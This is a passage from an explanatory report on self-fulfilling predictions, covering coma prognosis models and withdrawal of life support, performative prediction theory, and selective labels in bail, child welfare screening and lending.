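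*Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* (Rohaut, Calligaris and colleagues, 2024) studied forecasts by a specialist team in Paris for patients with various brain injuries. When the team used at least six kinds of test, its accuracy was 84.3%. Accuracy fell to 73.5% when the analysis excluded patients whose doctors had decided to withdraw treatment, or for whom the decision was unknown. Some of the fall could reflect the loss of clear cases that the team had judged correctly, so it doesn't directly measure the bias from self-fulfilling predictions.

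Rohaut and colleagues also trained a classifier on 200 of the patients, again excluding those whose treatment doctors had withdrawn. It was about as accurate as the specialists (60% against 63.5%). But doctors had decided to withdraw treatment from 60.8% of the patients with a poor prognosis, so the classifier had relatively few such patients to learn from. The researchers acknowledge that excluding these patients can't completely remove the bias. The patients who died after withdrawal differed from those who remained. They were more often on a ventilator without a surgical airway or feeding tube, which makes treatment easier to withdraw.

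### Finding withdrawals in hospital records

Developers need to identify the patients whose life-sustaining therapy was withdrawn before they can drop, weight or censor them. Diagnosis and billing codes identify these patients poorly, and reading every chart by hand is too slow for a large dataset. *Large-scale automated phenotyping of cardiac arrest and withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Clive, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to find them from codes and keywords in discharge summaries.

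The researchers used records from two Boston hospital systems and checked the cases by hand to make the labels reliable. Of 938 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, 444 (47%) died after withdrawal, 189 of them within three days of admission. When the researchers trained the withdrawal model on records from both systems, it identified 97% of the withdrawals among patients outside its training data, with an AUC of 0.992.

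The model did much worse when trained in one hospital system and tested in the other. A model trained on 94 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess found only 31 of 181 withdrawals (17%) at Mass General Brigham. A model trained at Mass General Brigham found 23 of 38 (61%) at Beth Israel Deaconess. Clive and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets and differences in how the hospitals write their notes. The AUC stayed around 0.9 in both directions, so the models could still rank patients fairly well, and adjusting the cutoff for the new hospital might recover many of the missed cases.

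Missed withdrawals would undo most of the benefit of correcting the labels. In the first example, suppose a tool finds only 17 of the 100 withdrawn patients. Developers drop those 17 and count the other 83 as ordinary deaths. They would then estimate the recovery rate at 52 of 183, or 28%. That is barely above the 26% they would get by counting every withdrawn patient as a poor outcome, and well below the true rate of 40%.

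The tool also doesn't provide all the information that some of the corrections need. Censoring requires the time of withdrawal, but Clive and colleagues approximated it by the time from admission to death. Weighting works best when researchers know what influenced the decision to withdraw, but the model relied more on words that record the withdrawal, such as the abbreviation for "comfort measures only", than on words that explain it, such as "poor prognosis".

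## What happens when a model is retrained on outcomes it influenced

Developers who retrain a coma prognosis model on recent hospital records fit it partly to deaths that an earlier version helped cause. The mathematics of this feedback loop developed from a much older argument about economic forecasts.

### Whether a public forecast can come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people bought and sold, and the economy would no longer match it. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes two formal replies from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Both proved that there is a forecast that will come true even though people react to it, as long as a small change in the forecast never makes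 the outcome jump.

The argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome it produces on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The curve linking them runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break, so it must meet the diagonal in at least one point, called a fixed point, where forecast and outcome are equal.

The proof doesn't show that the outcome at the fixed point is good. For example, a model might predict the chance of recovery, p, for a group of coma patients with identical records, 20% of whom would recover with continued treatment. If p is one third or more, doctors continue treating everyone. If p is lower, they withdraw treatment from a share 1 − 3p of the group, regardless of who would have recovered. The other 3p stay on treatment, and a fifth of them recover, so the observed recovery rate is 0.6p.

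The first model learned from patients who all received treatment, so it correctly predicts a 20% chance of recovery. Developers then retrain it on each new round of 100 patients and count every death after withdrawal of treatment as a failure to recover.

| Model | Predicted recovery | Patients withdrawn | Patients who recover | Recoveries lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 40 | 12 | 8 |
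| Second | 12% | 64 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Third | 7.2% | 78.4 | 4.3 | 15.7 |
| Fourth | 4.3% | 87 | 2.6 | 17.4 |
| Limit | 0% | 100 | 0 | 20 |

The gap between forecast and outcome shrinks from 8 percentage points to 4.8, then 2.9, then 1.7. Someone who monitored only calibration would think that every update had improved the model. But in this example, the forecast matches the outcome only at the one fixed point, zero survival, where everyone dies.

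### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is called a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that result when people use a model with parameters θ. In the coma example, the model has a single parameter, p, and D(p) is a group of patients in which a fraction 0.6p recover.

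A loss function scores each prediction, with higher numbers for worse ones. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of loss(Z; θ), with patients Z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that model's use produces.

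A version of the coin example from the same paper shows how the stable and optimal forecasts can differ. A coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and every 10 percentage points added to the forecast raise the chance of heads by 2 points. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast under squared error is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. This forecast is overconfident, but it makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average error slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183. The gap is small here, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable models can be far from optimal.

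Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reach a low error, which they call learning and steering. Learning fits the current data better, while steering shifts the data toward outcomes that are easier to predict. They compare stable models to echo chambers because the data that come back never contradict the model. A developer can check for stability simply by retraining the model and seeing whether anything changes. Optimality is much harder to check because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains, the developer would have to know how every other possible model would perform on the data it would produce.

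### When repeated retraining converges

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining settles on a single stable model, whatever the starting point:

ε < γ / β

- Sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. In the coma example, raising the forecast by 10 points raises observed recovery by at most 6, so ε is 0.6.
- Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. A high value holds the retrained model close to the best fit.
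- Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change. A low value means that a shift in the data pulls the best fit only a little.

Each retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous size. For squared error, (y − p)², both γ and β equal 2, so the factor in the coma example is 0.6, and the forecasts in the table fall toward zero at that rate. The factor is well below 1, so the theorem's condition holds and the model converges, which harms the patients.

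If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In the paper's simplest example, the outcome happens whenever the forecast is below one half and never otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. The septic shock ward had the same problem when recalibration switched early treatment off, because the next update would switch it on again.

### Why a forecast of zero gets the best score

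Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together. This result offers no reassurance in the coma example, because zero is both stable and optimal there.

A patient recovers with probability 0.6p, which gives a squared error of (1 − p)². Otherwise the error is p². The performative risk is therefore

0.6p(1 − p)² + (1 − 0.6p)p² = 0.6p − 0.2p².

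The expected squared error is 0 when the forecast chance of recovery, p, is 0. It rises to 0.112 when p is 20% and 0.178 when p is one third, and keeps rising for higher forecasts. A forecast of 0 has the lowest error because doctors then withdraw all treatment from the group and no one recovers, as predicted. Squared error measures only accuracy and gives no weight to whether patients recover.

A developer could avoid the collapse by excluding the withdrawn patients from the retraining data. In the first round, 12 of the 60 treated patients (20%) recover, and every later round gives the same rate because withdrawal here is unrelated to prognosis. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a more general result, in which a model that predicts what would happen without its deployment can be stable under suitably corrected retraining but doesn't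 minimize performative risk.

The family gets the right number from that model, but it would do badly in a routine evaluation. Its forecasts are 8 points above the observed recovery rate in every round, and its error is 0.112, compared with 0 for the zero model. A hospital that chose between them on accuracy would pick the model that predicts death for everyone. The correct forecast also doesn't fix the treatment policy, because doctors who see 20% still withdraw treatment from 40 of every 100 patients.

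### Adding patient outcomes to the objective

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that accuracy can be a paradoxical goal when predictions determine interventions, and that a loss can favor good outcomes as well as accuracy. In the extreme case, the loss is −y, where y is 1 for a patient who recovers and 0 for one who doesn't, so the best model is the one that leads to the most recoveries.

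In the coma example, this saves all 20 patients but makes the forecast false. Recovery is highest when doctors keep treating everyone, which they do only if the forecast is at least one third. Families would have to be told that the chance of recovery is 33% when it is actually 20%.

Combining accuracy and recoveries in one objective doesn't help. Suppose the model minimizes squared error minus a weight w for each recovery. For any w below 8/9, the best forecast is still zero. Above 8/9, it jumps to one third. No weight makes the true figure of 20% the best forecast, because the same number both describes the patient's prospects and controls what the doctors do.

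Inflated forecasts might not work for long. *When Predictions Shape Reality* reports an objection by Khosrowi that letting values shape a model can undermine its credibility. Doctors who noticed that far fewer than a third of their patients recovered would start to discount the forecast, which would change the relationship the developers had relied on.

Retraining also requires choosing which outcomes to reward. If only recoveries count, the best policy is to keep all 100 patients on treatment, including the 80 who won't recover, some of whom may survive in a condition they would have refused. A loss function is a poor place to make that choice because the family never sees it.

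The alternative is to forecast what would happen under each decision and let doctors and families weigh the results. Perdomo (2025) makes the related point in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that learning how outcomes respond to decisions can lead to an optimal model, while making forecasts match outcomes leads only to a stable one.

### Cutoffs and the heart-lung machine

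Doctors may not respond to forecasts as gradually as the rule 1 − 3p implies. If a hospital uses a cutoff to decide when to act, a tiny change in the forecast can reverse the decision. Perdomo notes that the usual convergence results do not cover such cutoffs, even though cutoffs are common in practice.

If doctors in the coma example instead withdraw treatment from everyone with a forecast below 10% and treat everyone else, there are two stable forecasts, 20% and zero. A model that starts at 11% moves to the correct figure of 20% after one retraining and stays there, while one that starts at 9% moves to zero and stays there. The two-point difference at the start, which could easily be chance, determines whether a fifth of the patients recover or none do.

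Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical ECMO case with this structure, in which a 9% forecast fell below a 10% cutoff and became 0% after retraining. If ECMO had improved until 25% of such patients could survive with it, a forecast of 25% would also have been stable.

Balcarcel and colleagues identify another mistake in the cutoff, which is based on the assumption that patients with the worst outlook have the least to gain. That may be true of someone with end-stage heart failure who can't have a transplant, but a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant may have an equally poor forecast and still benefit from the machine. They recommend updating models as medicine changes but acknowledge that there is little guidance on how to do so safely. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how forecasts and the resulting treatment might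 affect a model's later performance.

Perdomo proves that an algorithm can find a calibrated forecast even when outcomes change abruptly at a cutoff, if it can randomize. But calibrated forecasts can still lead to bad treatment decisions. On the septic shock ward, high-risk patients have a 40% risk without early treatment and 20% with it, and staff treat anyone whose forecast is above 30%. A model could toss a coin for each of these patients to choose between a forecast of 29.9% and one of 30.1%. Overall, 30% would develop shock, so the forecasts would be almost exactly right on average, but half the patients would miss an effective treatment by chance.

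### Separating the forecast's effect from the illness

A hospital could escape these traps if it knew how its forecasts affected outcomes. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) ask when ordinary records are enough to learn this. Their method trains a second model to predict each person's outcome from their features and the forecast they received. If it works, developers can give it a new model's forecasts and estimate their effects before anyone uses the new model.

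Most models are deterministic, so patients with the same features always get the same forecast. If everyone with a nearly flat EEG gets a forecast of a 5% chance of recovery and few of them recover, the cause could be the injury, the withdrawals of life support that followed the forecast, or both. The records contain no patient with the same EEG and a different forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no amount of such data can separate the two explanations.

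They identify three conditions that make it possible:

- The forecasts contain some randomness, so similar patients sometimes receive different ones.
- The deployed model is more complicated than the true relationship between features and outcomes. If recovery really falls in a straight line with severity but the forecasts follow a curve, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the forecasts.
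- The forecasts fall into categories, such as "poor" and "good". Patients just either side of a cutoff are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their outcomes points to the forecast.

Only the first condition avoids strong assumptions about the illness. The second requires a simple relationship between brain injury and recovery, and nobody knows whether the true relationship is simple enough. The third gives an answer for all patients only if the forecast adds the same amount to the effect of the illness for everyone. But withdrawal prevents a good recovery for a patient like Blake and not for a patient like Avery, who would not have had one anyway. A cutoff at 10% could therefore show what happens to patients with forecasts near 10%, but not to those with a forecast of 1%.

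All three also require the hospital to have stored the forecast each patient received. In simulations based on American census data, adding the forecasts as an input helped when one of the conditions held and made the second model less reliable when none did. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using the method for small changes to a model, because conclusions about a very different model depend more on the assumptions.

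### What a sequence of models reveals

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes that have two parts, one that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls the stable signal, and one that is proportional to the latest forecast. In this setting, three consecutive versions of the model are enough to work out both parts.

The coma forecasts fell by 8 points, from 20% to 12%, and then by 4.8 points, to 7.2%. Dividing 4.8 by 8 gives the strength of the feedback, 0.6. The stable signal is 12 − 0.6 × 20, which is zero. After two retrainings, an analyst could use these three forecasts to predict the collapse. But the calculation fails if doctors' habits or the treatments change between rounds.

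The forecasts do not collapse completely if doctors keep treating some patients whatever the forecast. If doctors always continue treatment for a random quarter of the group and apply the old rule to the rest, observed recovery becomes 0.05 + 0.45p, where p is the current forecast. With repeated retraining, the forecast falls from 20% to 14%, then 11.3%, and settles at about 9.1%, which is still less than half the true chance of recovery with treatment.

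Hardt also proves that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge even when the model's influence is very strong. The penalized model recovers the signal's direction, meaning the relative pattern of predictions, but not its size. That may be enough for ranking videos, one of Hardt's examples, but not for a family that needs to know whether the chance of recovery is 5% or 20%.

Other recent work suggests that starting with a good model offers little protection. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a system whose decisions make the outcome 20% more or less likely. The first model is unbiased, but after about 10,000 steps of retraining its errors settle at roughly 0.2 for each of two groups, in opposite directions. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) summarize research by Adam and colleagues in which heavy reliance on a model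 raised its false positive rate once it was retrained on cases it had predicted. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose detecting such effects by randomizing predictions, though they recognize that this may be unethical in some settings.

Small samples make the loop more dangerous. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) emphasizes that uncertainty spreads through the loop, because an error in one model changes the data for the next. If each round of the coma example had only 50 patients, there would be about a 27% chance that nobody recovered under the fourth model. The next model would predict a zero chance of recovery, and doctors would treat nobody, so later rounds could not correct the mistake.

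### Assumptions that irreversible action strains

The basic theory assumes that a given model produces the same data no matter when people use it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as an environment without memory. The assumption is partly reasonable for a hospital, because withdrawing treatment from earlier patients doesn't make new patients sicker. But doctors remember earlier cases, and after years of withdrawing treatment from a group, they may never have seen one of its members recover. They might then not believe a corrected forecast of 20%.

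*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the theory with memory, in which tomorrow's data depend on today's data as well as on the model. It finds a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. In the worst case, outcomes in the training sample confirm the forecasts while outcomes in the wider population contradict them. In the paper's example, which uses German records on job seekers, the guarantee on a model's accuracy weakens as more people enter job-training programs because of its predictions. By the same logic, a pilot hospital that acted on almost every poor prognosis would produce impressive results but learn very little about who could recover.

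The theory also treats each deployment as a step toward a solution. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that a model needs only a few retrainings to get close to a stable point, which helps a bank adjusting its credit scores. But in the coma example, the first four rounds prevented about 54 recoveries among 400 patients. Developers can retrain less often and collect more data each time, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss, but the extra data come from patients treated under the old forecast.

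Searching for an optimal model would be worse, because the developer has to deploy models that may be harmful to see what happens. For life support, this means withdrawing treatment from people to see how many die, whereas for a traffic forecast it means some drivers get home late.

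## Hidden errors in decisions on detention, child removal and credit

When doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis, they bring about the predicted death and lose the chance to see what continued treatment would have achieved. Outside medicine, these two effects often occur separately. Jailing a defendant who is predicted to miss a court date keeps the prediction from coming true, but no one learns whether it was right. A lender who charges a risky borrower more finds out whether the borrower repays, but if the borrower defaults, the higher cost may have been the cause.

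The two effects need different corrections. Researchers can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they have to estimate it. When a borrower defaults, the outcome is recorded, but researchers have to work out how much of the risk came from the price of the loan.

### Outcomes that judges never see

In an American bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on the risk that the person will miss court or commit a crime. Risk tools predict the same outcomes, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that past bail decisions have censored the data, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. Researchers call it the selective labels problem when a decision about a person determines whether the data include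 that person's outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data learns only about people whom a human had already selected, so its predictions address a narrower question than its developers intended.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge jails 50 of them because of something the records omit, such as a threat made in court. Of the 50 who are released, 5 miss their court date, but 25 of the jailed defendants would have missed theirs. A model trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% risk for anyone with this record, although 30% of the whole group would have missed court if everyone had been released. The missing outcomes make the model too optimistic about the people judges tend to jail, whereas a model in coma care becomes too pessimistic if deaths after life support is withdrawn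 are counted as failures to recover.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 90 | 70 |
| Released and miss court | 18 | 10 |

The lenient judge releases 20 more people and sees 8 more missed court dates, so those 20 had about a 40% risk of missing their date. This assumes that the lenient judge also releases everyone the strict judge would. The risk for the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jails can't be estimated from this comparison, so if the court released everyone, between 18 and 28 people would miss their date.

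Researchers can use the same data to test an algorithm. They start with the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and suppose that the 20 the algorithm rates riskiest had been jailed instead. The outcomes of the other 70 are known. If fewer than 10 of them missed court, the algorithm did better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences in leniency between judges to study bail decisions in New York City. In one simulation, its algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. These figures depend partly on estimated outcomes for jailed defendants, including those whom even the most lenient judges detained. For this last group, the researchers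 tried several assumptions about what judges might have noticed that was not in the records.

The study also found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of this research (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). Strict judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than starting with the riskiest.

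Later studies support part of this result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 reanalysis by Rambachan, who used the same data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm's decisions in the cases where those judges made such mistakes improved the results. Whether replacing every decision would help depended on how much weight a policymaker gave to each kind of error.

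*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a mid-Atlantic city who could override an algorithm's advice. It extrapolated from the judges' different release rates to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, with a method that doesn't require the judges to be equally skilled. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm didn't have.

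The first randomized field trial, which included 1,891 cases, was less encouraging for algorithms. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score based on nine factors. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. A related analysis found that the score alone made more errors than the judges and was unnecessarily harsh. The trial doesn't refute the New York study, which simulated the gains from a different and more complex model, but it does show that courts can't assume similar gains from other tools.

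Mertens and colleagues worried that one-sided feedback would make doctors more pessimistic, and Angelova and colleagues found a comparable reaction among the less skilled bail judges. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offense, these judges detained many more low-risk defendants in other cases, but misconduct rates did not detectably improve.

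Algorithmic recommendations can also make judges more lenient. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that when the algorithm had recommended leniency, judges worried less about their reputations if a release went badly.

All these estimates are weakest for defendants whom almost no judge releases. When judges may know more than the data show, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) therefore reports bounds instead of a single figure, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gets only partial answers.

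### Predicting a decision by the authorities

Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. It predicts whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years, so the authorities themselves decide whether the forecast comes true.

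*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains why the tool predicts child removal. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The developers dropped that prediction because repeated reports can come from a custody dispute, Black children were most overrepresented at the reporting stage, and including it did not improve how well scores matched hospital records of injuries. They kept removal because it indicates a serious safety problem and because true rates of abuse are nearly impossible to measure.

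The second version had selective labels too. Its developers had 82,211 records of a child named in a report, but trained the model only on the 45,801 that the county had investigated. This kept the model from learning that families the county ignored were safe. But the score forecasts removal "if the referral is screened-in", in the words of the county's 2018 FAQ, so the screener can't use it to predict what would happen to the child without an investigation.

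Training on investigated families also can't correct for uneven decisions after the investigation. Suppose children in two neighborhoods face the same danger, but courts remove 12 of every 100 investigated children in one and 8 in the other. The model will rate the first neighborhood's children as higher risk, and new data will seem to confirm this as long as the courts keep deciding the same way.

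*Using algorithms in child welfare* (Child Welfare Monitor, 2023) describes critics' concern that such tools reproduce the biases of the system that supplied the data. The tool's inputs include a family's history with child protection, jail, juvenile probation and behavioral health services, so families with more official contact have more that can count against them. An investigation prompted by a high score also becomes part of the history used to calculate the next score. In discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, participants objected to what they saw as widening surveillance and said the money would do more good if given directly to families.

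Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge "valid concerns" that the model may predict how the child welfare system responds rather than the danger to the child. To check, they compared scores with hospital visits, which officials don't decide. The table shows the odds of a visit after a high-risk report relative to other reports, where 1 means no difference. They used cancer as a control because abuse doesn't cause it.

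| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The scores clearly carry some information about harm, though less for Black children. Among children who aren't Black, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report (95% interval 1.16 to 2.43), an association no weaker than the one with abuse. For these children, that contradicts the developers' conclusion from the cancer results that the tool picks out only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. Something else, such as how often families use the hospital, may explain part of the association.

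The county also replies that investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it can't influence their view of whether to remove a child (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). This is a real safeguard, and few coma studies report a similar one for the treating team. But the score can still lead to a removal by triggering an investigation. The highest scores do this unless a supervisor overrides the default, which supervisors did in about a quarter of cases in an early study.

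A Stanford evaluation, summarized in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), found that removals following investigations fell at every level of risk. If the tool were driving a runaway loop, they should have risen. Removals fell less for reports that the law requires the county to investigate, where the tool plays no role. Another study estimated that the gap in removal rates between Black and White children shrank from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points. However, the county changed other policies at the same time, and the evaluation's later period included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Fewer removals also don't show that the right children stayed at home.

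A randomized trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, avoids much of this uncertainty. The tool reduced the gap in injury hospitalizations between Black and White children by 56%. This is stronger evidence than a change in removals because hospitalizations reflect harm to children and don't depend on a court's decision.

Staff follow these scores only in part. When a fault made Allegheny's system display some wrong scores, screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored the middle ones, and rarely changed a decision to match a score. Partial reliance on the scores weakens any feedback loop, but it also limits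 what an accurate tool could achieve.

Allegheny County still uses the tool. Its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the county's 2024 research summary says it predicts court-ordered removal. A screener who read only the web page could think the score predicts abuse rather than a court order.

### Refusing a loan and raising its price

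A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how retraining can then make a model's forecasts worse. In its example, there are two types of applicant, and all of them would repay. The lender's model accepts only one type, which makes up 10% of applicants. Each retraining uses only those loans, all of them repaid, and so raises the forecast repayment rate for the accepted type. Because the model has a single adjustable parameter, this also lowers the forecast for everyone else. The forecast for the refused 90% eventually falls as low as the model allows, and the lender has no repayment data from them to correct it.

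A more flexible model could avoid this mistake, but it would still have no repayment data on refused applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping those applicants in the training data with a range for their chance of repayment, then fitting the model to a worst case within that range. In their simulated lending experiments, the results were close to those from training with every outcome known. The method is less informative when the range is wide, and without outside knowledge the range runs from 0% to 100%.

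Raising the interest rate on a loan is different because it can cause the predicted default. Perdomo and colleagues used this example to introduce performative prediction. A three-year loan of $10,000 costs about $313 a month at 8% interest and $392 at 24%. A borrower who can pay $350 a month can afford only the first. Suppose a model predicts that 20 of 100 applicants will default, so the lender charges all of them 24%, and 20 do default. If only 12 would have defaulted at 8%, the higher rate caused the other 8 defaults, but the forecast still looks perfectly calibrated. Retraining on these results would leave the forecast unchanged, so it is stable despite the harm.

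The lender can't measure this effect by comparing people who pay different rates, because riskier applicants get higher rates. A high rate also changes who takes the loan, since applicants with better offers go elsewhere. Either pattern would produce more defaults at high rates even if the rates themselves caused none.

To learn about refused applicants, some lenders approve a few who fall below the cutoff. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default, so it breaks even when 80% repay. Its model predicts 70% repayment for a group of 4,000 applicants, and it approves 200 of them at random. If the model is right, 60 will default and the lender will lose $100,000. If 172 repay instead (86%), the lender earns $60,000 and learns that it has been refusing profitable customers. The 95% interval for the group's repayment rate is then about 80.5% to 90%, with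 its lower end just above the break-even point.

The lender has to choose the applicants at random. If loan officers approved the 200 most promising people, the result would overstate how many of the rest would repay. The loans also need an ordinary interest rate, since a penalty rate could cause some of the defaults the lender is trying to predict. Borrowers take a risk too, because those who default are left with debts and a damaged credit record.

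### Comparison with withdrawal of life support

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) applies the idea of selective labels to brain injury. But there are usually more ways to discover a mistake in decisions on detention, child removal and credit than in decisions about brain injury.

| Action | How final is it? | Can the error surface later? | Do comparable people escape it? |
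|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing life support | Death usually follows | Almost never | Rarely, where withdrawal is routine |
| Pretrial detention | It ends, but the lost time doesn't come back | Only indirectly, from behavior after release | Yes, if they get a lenient judge |
| Removing a child | A court can return the child, but not the time apart | Partly, if the child later lives safely at home | Yes, if officials judge a similar case differently |
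| Refusing a loan | The applicant can try again | Yes, if another lender approves a similar loan | Yes, at other lenders or through test approvals |
| Charging a higher rate | The lender can lower it until the borrower defaults | The default is visible, but its cause isn't | Yes, if similar borrowers pay less |

Lenient and strict decision-makers are harder to compare in hospitals than in courts. Courts record which judge heard a case, and assignment can be close to random. In hospitals, several doctors may share a patient's care, and families take part in decisions about life support. Even with good records, comparing doctors would provide little information about patients whose treatment almost every doctor would stop, just as comparing judges provides little about defendants whom every judge jails.

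A court also can't use the medical evidence to decide how many false positives to accept. An accurate forecast can help a family follow the patient's wishes, whereas detention harms the defendant to protect other people or the court's schedule. A patient like Avery, who would have had a poor outcome anyway, may lose little through withdrawal, but even a defendant who would have missed court loses months of freedom. A judge may also have milder options than detention. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, the more skilled judges were much more likely to set conditions such as treatment for substance abuse.

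Longer follow-up helps in coma care because it makes it clearer whether a patient will wake. In child welfare, tracking court removals for longer only gives a more complete record of what courts do. To find out whether a child was in danger, researchers need an outcome that the authorities don't control, such as injuries treated in hospital.

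## How to gather evidence that the prediction did not produce

Researchers in Allegheny County could compare risk scores with injuries treated in hospital, an outcome that courts don't decide. Coma researchers have almost no outcome that is similarly independent of the decision, because withdrawing treatment determines whether the patient lives. They can hide the forecast from doctors, choose at random which doctors see it, or study patients whose treatment continued despite a poor prognosis.

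### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, a model makes forecasts for current patients, but nobody treating them sees the results. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes this as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting care. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a silent trial for six months in 2024 with a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the model made predictions for 1,052 admissions, and the hospital stored them where clinicians couldn't see them.

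Such a trial is fairly cheap and shows whether the model works on new patients and live data. It can't directly show what clinicians would do with the forecasts, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that researchers vary hugely in how they run silent trials and what they measure.

Running a model silently keeps its forecasts from influencing treatment, but doctors can still act on the signs the model uses. If the model marks patients with nearly flat EEGs as hopeless, doctors can read the same EEGs and withdraw treatment. If they do so for 90% of the marked patients, most of the model's errors stay hidden, as the test's did in the earlier example, and showing doctors the forecasts would hide few more.

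Researchers can check for this bias by reporting how many patients with a poor forecast stayed on treatment. In this case only 10% did, so the accuracy score is weak evidence that the forecasts were correct. If treatment had been withdrawn about as often from patients with good forecasts, the bias would probably be much smaller.

Hiding the EEG as well would solve the problem in principle, but it could harm patients. Mertens and colleagues note that EEG monitoring also detects epileptic activity, which doctors may be able to treat. Sometimes the experimental test provides the best prognostic information available, and a doctor may have to ask for it. Mertens and colleagues recommend blinding the treating staff whenever patient care allows. If doctors use a research result, the researchers should remove that patient from the data or at least report what happened. But doctors are most likely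 to ask for the result in difficult cases, so removing these patients leaves a sample that is easier to predict.

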